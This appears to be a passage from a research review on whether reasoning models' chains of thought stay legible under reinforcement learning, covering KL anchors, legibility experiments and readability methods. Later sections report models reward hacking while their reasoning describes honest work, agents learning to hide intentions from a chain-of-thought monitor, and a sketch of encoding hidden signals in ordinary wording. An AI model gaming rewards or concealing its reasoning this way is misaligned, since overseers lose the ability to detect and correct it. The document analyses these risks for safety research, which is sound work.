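The first theorem shows that rising reward alone doesn't prevent extreme drift. It doesn't show that training produces such drift, because no training algorithm would follow the artificial sequence in the proof. Sullivan and Koller say that outcome-only reward allows drift but doesn't cause it, and that a supervised run may drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task. They also prove a third theorem, about how much limiting drift reduces reward.

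### The experiment with three small models

Sullivan and Koller trained three base models on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems with written solutions. Llama and Gemma had about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen had 1.5 billion. They trained each model separately by reinforcement learning on the answers and by supervised fine-tuning on the solutions, with five random seeds for each method, for 30 runs in all.

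Sullivan and Koller also used the small models to test the hypothesis that drift occurs only where a model has to find new ways of solving a problem, because new ways of writing could appear along with them. Reinforcement learning sometimes only strengthens what a model can already do, which researchers call behavior sharpening, and Sullivan and Koller expected no drift in those cases.

Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but like Llama and Gemma, it kept writing after its answer and invented new questions. Its accuracy was about 61% if its first and last answers both count. Roughly two thirds of its later gain came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma solved almost none of the problems before training.

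To measure legibility, the researchers cut off each piece of reasoning at 10% intervals, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small chat models then guessed the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the answer of the model that wrote the reasoning, even when that answer was wrong. In a second test, the other four runs of the same model and training method did the guessing.

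The lower half of the table gives the area between the legibility curves of the two training methods. A negative number means the reasoning trained with reinforcement learning was harder to follow. The "matched" rows compare versions with about the same accuracy.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy before training, first or last answer** | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| **Accuracy after reinforcement learning** | 23% | 12% | 79% |
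| **Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning** | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| **Outside readers, best versions** | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| **Outside readers, matched versions** | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| **Sister runs as readers, best versions** | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| **Sister runs as readers, matched versions** | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

As hypothesized, legibility fell relative to supervised training for the two models that had to learn something new, but not for Qwen. The models did use their reasoning. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning of similar length from another problem, the probability of the original answer fell sharply, by at least 0.84 in Qwen's reinforcement learning runs.

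The effect is probably small, though. The areas more likely count each tenth of the reasoning as one unit, which would mean that outside readers guessed Llama's and Gemma's answers only about 2 to 3 percentage points less often on average. If the areas instead used a scale from 0 to 1, the value of 0.56 for Qwen's sister runs would require an implausibly large gap between the curves, since the first few fragments reveal almost nothing.

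The drift in the published samples also looks mild. When asked the cost of a $100 dog grooming with a 30% discount, Llama correctly answered $70 but called it "the total cost of the dog" in its reasoning. This is drift in meaning, like the "tree" that meant "ground", although a person would follow it easily. Gemma wrote "Chicken sausages are 38." In another problem, Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23", which is wrong as written but gives the right answer.

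### What the readers measured

How well the answer can be guessed from a fragment of a solution depends on both how clear the text is and how early the deciding numbers appear. After reinforcement learning, Llama's solutions often restate the facts of the problem before calculating, while the human solutions in GSM8K start calculating immediately. Clear reasoning that reaches the key step late would therefore score as less legible.

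The three models used as readers had only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and were weak at math. Their training may also have shifted their language. Sullivan and Koller argue that different models are unlikely to have drifted in the same way, so their average should approximate human language, but no people read the texts.

The comparison between sister runs resembles cross-play in Hanabi. Llama and Gemma runs from different seeds read each other's text less well after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. But the experiment did not test how well each run reads its own text, so the cross-play gap is unknown. Sister runs may instead have struggled with the same features that troubled outside readers, whose comprehension dropped more.

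Only Qwen sharpened existing behavior, so any other trait unique to Qwen could explain its result equally well. All the evidence comes from one set of school problems, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of their models' reasoning became as illegible as the worst passages from leading models.

### Why reinforcement learning may stay close to its start

Other research suggests that drift should be limited even without an anchor. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on math, science questions and tool use, using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The reward depended only on success, with no KL penalty. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their skill at unrelated tasks as they improved at the new one, while the supervised models lost much more, especially in math. The loss was closely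 related to how far a model had moved from its starting point in KL divergence, and reinforcement learning moved models less.

They attribute this to the source of the training examples. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it can only strengthen what the model already writes with some probability. Supervised training pulls the model toward text from elsewhere, even text it would have been very unlikely to write. Training only on the model's own correct attempts, without penalizing the wrong ones, gave nearly the same result as full reinforcement learning, which supports this explanation.

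Suppose a model solves a problem in ordinary English 30% of the time, solves it in a private shorthand 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. If training removes the failures and keeps the ratio of English to shorthand the same, the model writes English 97% of the time and shorthand 3%. Of all perfectly accurate policies, this one is closest to the starting policy, with a divergence of ln(1/0.31), or 1.2 nats. A policy that used only shorthand would be 4.6 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with a reward of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning converges to the closest perfectly accurate policy.

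The theorem is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's first one, which covers every sequence of models with rising reward, including sequences that no learning algorithm would produce. The two groups also measure drift from different points. Supervised training on human solutions can move a model far from its start while bringing it closer to how people write.

The difficulty of the task may determine which tendency prevails. In the simplified setting, a model that starts out solving a problem with probability p must move at least ln(1/p) nats from its starting policy to solve it every time. Using accuracy before training as a rough value of p, this minimum is 0.5 nats for Qwen, 2.5 for Llama and 3.5 for Gemma. A large move need not make the language strange, because the nearest policy that always succeeds writes only what the starting model already wrote when it succeeded. But when successes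 are rare, training has few examples to learn from, and it reinforces any odd phrases in them as much as the useful steps. This may be how new tasks lead to drift, although neither study tests it.

Shenfeld and colleagues caution that their results come from models of moderate size and may not hold for frontier models. Their theorem also assumes that any mixture of two possible policies is itself possible, which is not generally true of neural networks.

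### Language models trained by self-play

The question should be more pressing in self-play, because the model practices with a partner that changes as it does. Researchers have begun to train reasoning models this way, but none of the studies discussed here measured whether outsiders can still follow the reasoning, and there may be no published measurement.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by having them play two-player zero-sum language games against themselves, which improved their reasoning on other tasks. In one training condition, after 200 steps the models produced more and more empty thinking traces and no longer did well outside the games. Training with a reward that doesn't depend on the written reasoning can therefore eliminate that reasoning, and a test of legibility might not detect this.

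*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared self-play with reinforcement learning on checkable answers and with supervised fine-tuning. It tracked how random the models' choices were, how many of their parameters changed, and how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. By the last measure, self-play did not improve the models beyond what their base models could already do. If that holds more widely, Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis would predict little drift from this kind of self-play, but the study did not examine the models' language.

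## What a KL anchor can guarantee about readable reasoning

Diplodocus kept human conventions because its search penalized departures from a model of human play. Many language models have trained under the same penalty, with an earlier version of themselves as the anchor. Whether this keeps their reasoning readable depends on what KL divergence measures and how much of it developers allow.

### The starting model as anchor

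Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a common objective for fine-tuning a language model as

E[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a complete text, r(x) is its reward, π₀ is the model before this training, and β is the weight of the penalty. This is piKL's objective with β in place of λ and π₀ in place of τ, so it has the same solution, which multiplies each text's probability under π₀ by exp(r(x)/β) and scales the results to add up to 1.

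Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayesian inference, which revises a prior belief using new evidence. The starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. They also explain that without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward writes the best-scoring text every time, so even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would destroy the variety of the model's writing.

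Jacob and colleagues used networks that imitated human players as anchors, whereas a language model's anchor is the model from the previous stage of training. A base model imitates human writing fairly well, but if the starting model's language has already drifted, the penalty keeps the new model close to the drifted language.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the exact solution multiplies the probability of any attempt by at most 1/p, where p is the share of the starting model's attempts that are correct. If the starting model solves the problem half the time and writes something unreadable in 1% of its attempts, the trained model writes something unreadable in at most 2%. If the starting model solves the problem only once in 100 attempts, the limit is 100%, so there is no guarantee. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the new and difficult tasks where Sullivan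 and Koller expect language to drift.

### Which developers keep the penalty

The KL penalty became standard in training on human ratings. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reward in such training comes from a second model, which learned to predict ratings from texts written by the reference model. This second model is probably least reliable on unfamiliar texts, which is a reason to stay close to the reference. A program that checks a math answer works equally well no matter how the reasoning is written, so this reason doesn't apply. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory needed for the reference copy of the model.

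Developers of reasoning models mostly use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same problem. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the original version of GRPO includes the KL penalty, but developers have since differed on whether to keep it.

DeepSeek kept a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, but according to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so its anchor moved about 25 times. A moving anchor limits how fast a model changes, but the model can still end up far from its starting point.

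The weight was also so small that, by the argument behind piKL's first theorem, it limits the divergence only to 1,000 nats per attempt for one point of reward. The exact figure is uncertain because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

Mistral removed the KL penalty. Its paper *Magistral* (2025) explains that the model moved far from the reference during GRPO training even with the penalty, so keeping a copy of the reference was not worth the computation. That drift is also evidence that real training does not reach the exact solution, which is only 4.6 nats from the starting model for a problem that model solves once in 100 attempts.

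Other researchers disagree about whether the penalty hurts:

- *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the weight to 0 because the penalty limits the search for new reasoning strategies.
- In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it raised GRPO's average accuracy on five tests from 53.4% to 54.0%, but lowered the accuracy of the paper's own method from 54.1% to 53.3%.
- *APO* (2025), which trained models on images and text, found that reasoning improved faster without the penalty but later began to decline. The model with the penalty stayed ahead on general tests, which the paper attributes to less forgetting.

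*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) drops the usual KL penalty on the task it trains and instead applies one, with the anchor as the first argument, to a separate set of prompts where the model should keep its old behavior.

These comparisons concern accuracy, length and general skills, not whether people can follow the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller's experiment doesn't show whether an anchor helps with that, because they used DAPO, a version of GRPO without the KL penalty. An anchor might have kept their models' reasoning more legible.

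### What a KL budget buys

Suppose a developer does keep a model within a fixed divergence of its anchor. To see what this prevents, sort all possible texts into two groups, such as those a reader can follow and those a reader can't. If the anchor writes unreadable texts with probability p and the model with probability q, then

KL(model ‖ anchor) ≥ q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

because merging texts into groups can only lower the divergence. The same formula applies to any other behavior. The table shows the highest rate that each budget allows, counting the divergence over a whole text.

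| Budget per text | Anchor does it once in 100 texts | Anchor does it once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| **0.01 nats** | 2.7% | 0.16% |
| **0.1 nats** | 8% | 1.2% |
| **1 nat** | 36% | 9.5% |
| **5 nats** | 100% | 41% |
| **14 nats** | 100% | 100% |

A policy that always produces a phrase the anchor writes once in a million times has a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats from the anchor. This is a real restriction on short texts.

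However, reasoning is long, and a per-token budget grows with its length. A budget of 0.05 nats per token is slightly less than the KL divergence from turning an even choice between two words into a two-to-one preference. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, it adds up to 50 nats, enough for three of the one-in-a-million phrases in every text. At 30,000 tokens, it reaches 1,500 nats, enough for more than 100 of them.

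The penalty still prevents a model from writing its whole chain of thought in gibberish, unless its anchor does so too. If each token of a garbled passage adds 5 nats of KL, 1,000 such tokens add 5,000 nats, 100 times the budget.

Short garbled passages are harder to exclude, because the divergence is an average over texts. A passage of 100 garbled tokens adds 500 nats in the text that contains it, but if only 1% of the model's texts contain one, the average rises by about 5 nats. Someone who reads the reasoning to catch rare misbehavior may care most about that 1%.

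Repetition probably lowers the KL penalty further. The anchor's probabilities depend on the text so far, and language models tend to continue patterns in that text, as Cicero's model did with its own dull messages. An invented abbreviation may therefore incur a large penalty the first time it appears but only a small one after that.

A developer could instead choose β large enough to guarantee a small budget. Guaranteeing at most 0.1 nats per text for one point of reward would require a β of 10, and the solution would then raise a success rate of 50% to only 52.5%. The actual divergence would be far below 0.1 nats, so the guarantee is very cautious, but a developer who relied on this limit alone for certainty would give up nearly all the benefit of training.

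### Ordinary wording with other meanings

The KL penalty compares the probabilities of texts. It does not measure what the model takes its words to mean, so a fluent text can carry a private code with only a small penalty.

Suppose the anchor begins a certain step with "Let me check" or "Let me verify", each with probability one half. A trained model could use the first when it has noticed a flaw in the problem's tests and the second when it has not. Each such yes-or-no signal adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence, so a limit of 50 nats allows 72 signals, and every sentence would look normal. This example doesn't show that models do this, only that the penalty would barely discourage it.

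The same gap appears without any code. Sullivan and Koller's Llama model called the price of a grooming "the total cost of the dog", using common words in a common order. A penalty on rare strings does little to prevent a model from using an ordinary phrase to refer to the wrong thing.

The penalty also doesn't require the answer to follow from the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* offers some evidence that it can lead to answers that don't match the reasoning. The paper uses open models to repeat an earlier experiment on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the task. When training included a KL penalty, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

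A likely explanation is that the starting model almost always writes about solving the problem, so text about cheating incurs a large penalty. Cheating may need only a few unusual lines in the answer, while an open plan to cheat makes the reasoning unusual as well. The model can then get the reward with the smallest penalty by writing the usual reasoning and cheating anyway. The penalty also had a benefit, since models trained without it misbehaved more outside the original task.

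### Does a cap on drift cap reward?

In their third theorem, Sullivan and Koller state that, for any limit on language drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that developers must accept more drift to keep improving models at the frontier.

The proof has three steps:

1. The best possible model always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, and Sullivan and Koller put the human distribution first in the divergence, so this model's drift is infinite.
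2. The best model within any finite limit is therefore not the best possible one.
3. Mixing in a little of the best possible model raises the reward. The mixture must lie outside the limit, since otherwise it would have been the best model inside it.

The proof is correct, but it does not say how much reward a limit costs. Take a problem with two possible answers, which people choose equally often after writing the same reasoning. Perhaps half of them copy the wrong number at the end. A model can keep the reasoning exactly as people write it and change only how often it ends with the right answer. The divergence for 90% accuracy is

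0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

and for 99% it is 1.61 nats. A limit of 5 nats would cost about one wrong answer in 88,000.

The infinite drift in the first step also depends on the order of the divergence. The next table compares Sullivan and Koller's order with piKL's for problems that people solve 50% or 1% of the time. The figures are in nats and assume that the model otherwise changes as little as possible.

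| Model's accuracy | Human first, people 50% | Human first, people 1% | Model first, people 50% | Model first, people 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 0.51 | 2.22 | 0.37 | 3.82 |
| **99%** | 1.61 | 4.50 | 0.64 | 4.50 |
| **99.9%** | 2.76 | 6.78 | 0.69 | 4.59 |
| **100%** | Infinite | Infinite | 0.69 | 4.61 |

When the model's distribution comes first in the KL divergence, a policy can reach perfect accuracy at a finite divergence. The policy that does so with the smallest divergence writes what people write when they get the answer right, in the same proportions. Once the limit on divergence is loose enough to allow that policy, loosening it further gains no reward, so the theorem does not carry over to piKL's penalty, which also puts the model first.

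Sullivan and Koller anticipate the objection that the reasoning can stay the same while only the answers change. They reply that this is also language drift. On a frontier problem that people usually get wrong, a model that kept human reasoning but gave correct answers would be writing faulty arguments followed by right conclusions, so the meaning of the text would have shifted.

The reply is strong for problems that people almost never solve. Even their occasional right answers may be lucky guesses after bad reasoning, so copying those texts would not produce sound explanations. The reply is weaker for problems that some people solve properly, because the model can learn to write their reasoning more often. In the copying example, the words keep their meaning when the model stops making the slip. A model may also ignore its faulty text and find the answer some other way, in which case the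 text doesn't show the model's reasoning, but the words still mean the same thing.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not shown how steeply reward falls as the limit tightens, and that some tasks may need very little drift. They also have not tested the theorem experimentally. They cite as support DeepSeek's finding that rewarding a model for using one language harmed its performance, but the harm was slight and other developers did not see it.

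### Training the reasoning to stay readable

The most direct alternative to an anchor is to show the model readable examples, as DeepSeek did for R1. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in a conversational style, then a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

Examples of this kind change the model's starting point but stop constraining it once reward training resumes. DeepSeek's examples also led R1 to say "I" more often than R1-Zero, because DeepSeek preferred first-person reasoning. DeepSeek warns that this vivid style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Readable reasoning may reflect the examples more than how the model reached its answer.

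A second method rewards one visible feature of the text, such as its language. DeepSeek tested its language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept language mixing under control, which otherwise increased during training. Math scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

Mistral had seen its models mix English, Chinese and Russian in otherwise coherent reasoning. It translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to a reward that was otherwise at most 1 when a program judged the problem, reasoning and answer to be in the same language. Mistral reports that performance on reasoning tasks held up. Such a reward is easy to compute, but it checks only the language, so it could reward unreadable text like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3, which consists entirely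 of English words.

A third method leaves the raw reasoning alone and produces a readable version afterward. Mistral instructs the model to draft its thoughts first and then write a self-contained summary. DeepSeek used another model to turn R1-Zero's raw reasoning into clean solutions and told it not to add any steps. DeepSeek also applied its helpfulness reward only to R1's final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

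Users have built similar tools for the dense style of Anthropic's Claude models. In an example from Sullivan and Koller, one of these tools turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." This works because the original's meaning is still recoverable. If the language has drifted further, the rewriting model has to guess and may produce a clear explanation that the original did not contain. Anyone checking for bad intentions would still need to read the raw text.

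### What happens when reward reaches the reasoning

Developers could also reward reasoning that looks honest, or penalize reasoning that mentions cheating. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) tested this by using GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model. GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking by reading the model's reasoning than a monitor that saw only actions and answers. When the monitor was added to the reward, light training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with heavier training they learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat.

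Google saw a similar effect by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts had also been reading the model's reasoning in a small training run that did not feed into any product. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the model at the start and end of the run:

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| **Words about shortcuts in the reasoning** | Down 61% |
| **Signs of shortcuts in the solutions** | Up 26% |
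| **Shortcuts the reasoning did not mention** | From 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |

Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty did not have access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence comes from one pair of small runs.

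Leaving the reasoning alone avoids this incentive to hide things, but it leaves the reasoning free to drift again under outcome-only reward. It is also hard to do completely. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward covered R1's reasoning as well as its answers, and training on the visible answers can affect the reasoning too.

A KL penalty falls between these options. It pushes the reasoning toward the starting model's habits rather than away from a particular topic. But if the starting model seldom wrote about shortcuts, the penalty also discourages mentioning them, much as Google's penalty did. The honest-looking reasoning of the cheating models suggests that this can happen.

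The starting model may also be able to reason without writing anything down. If so, a model that stayed very close to this anchor would keep that ability and could still work out part of an answer without showing it in the text.
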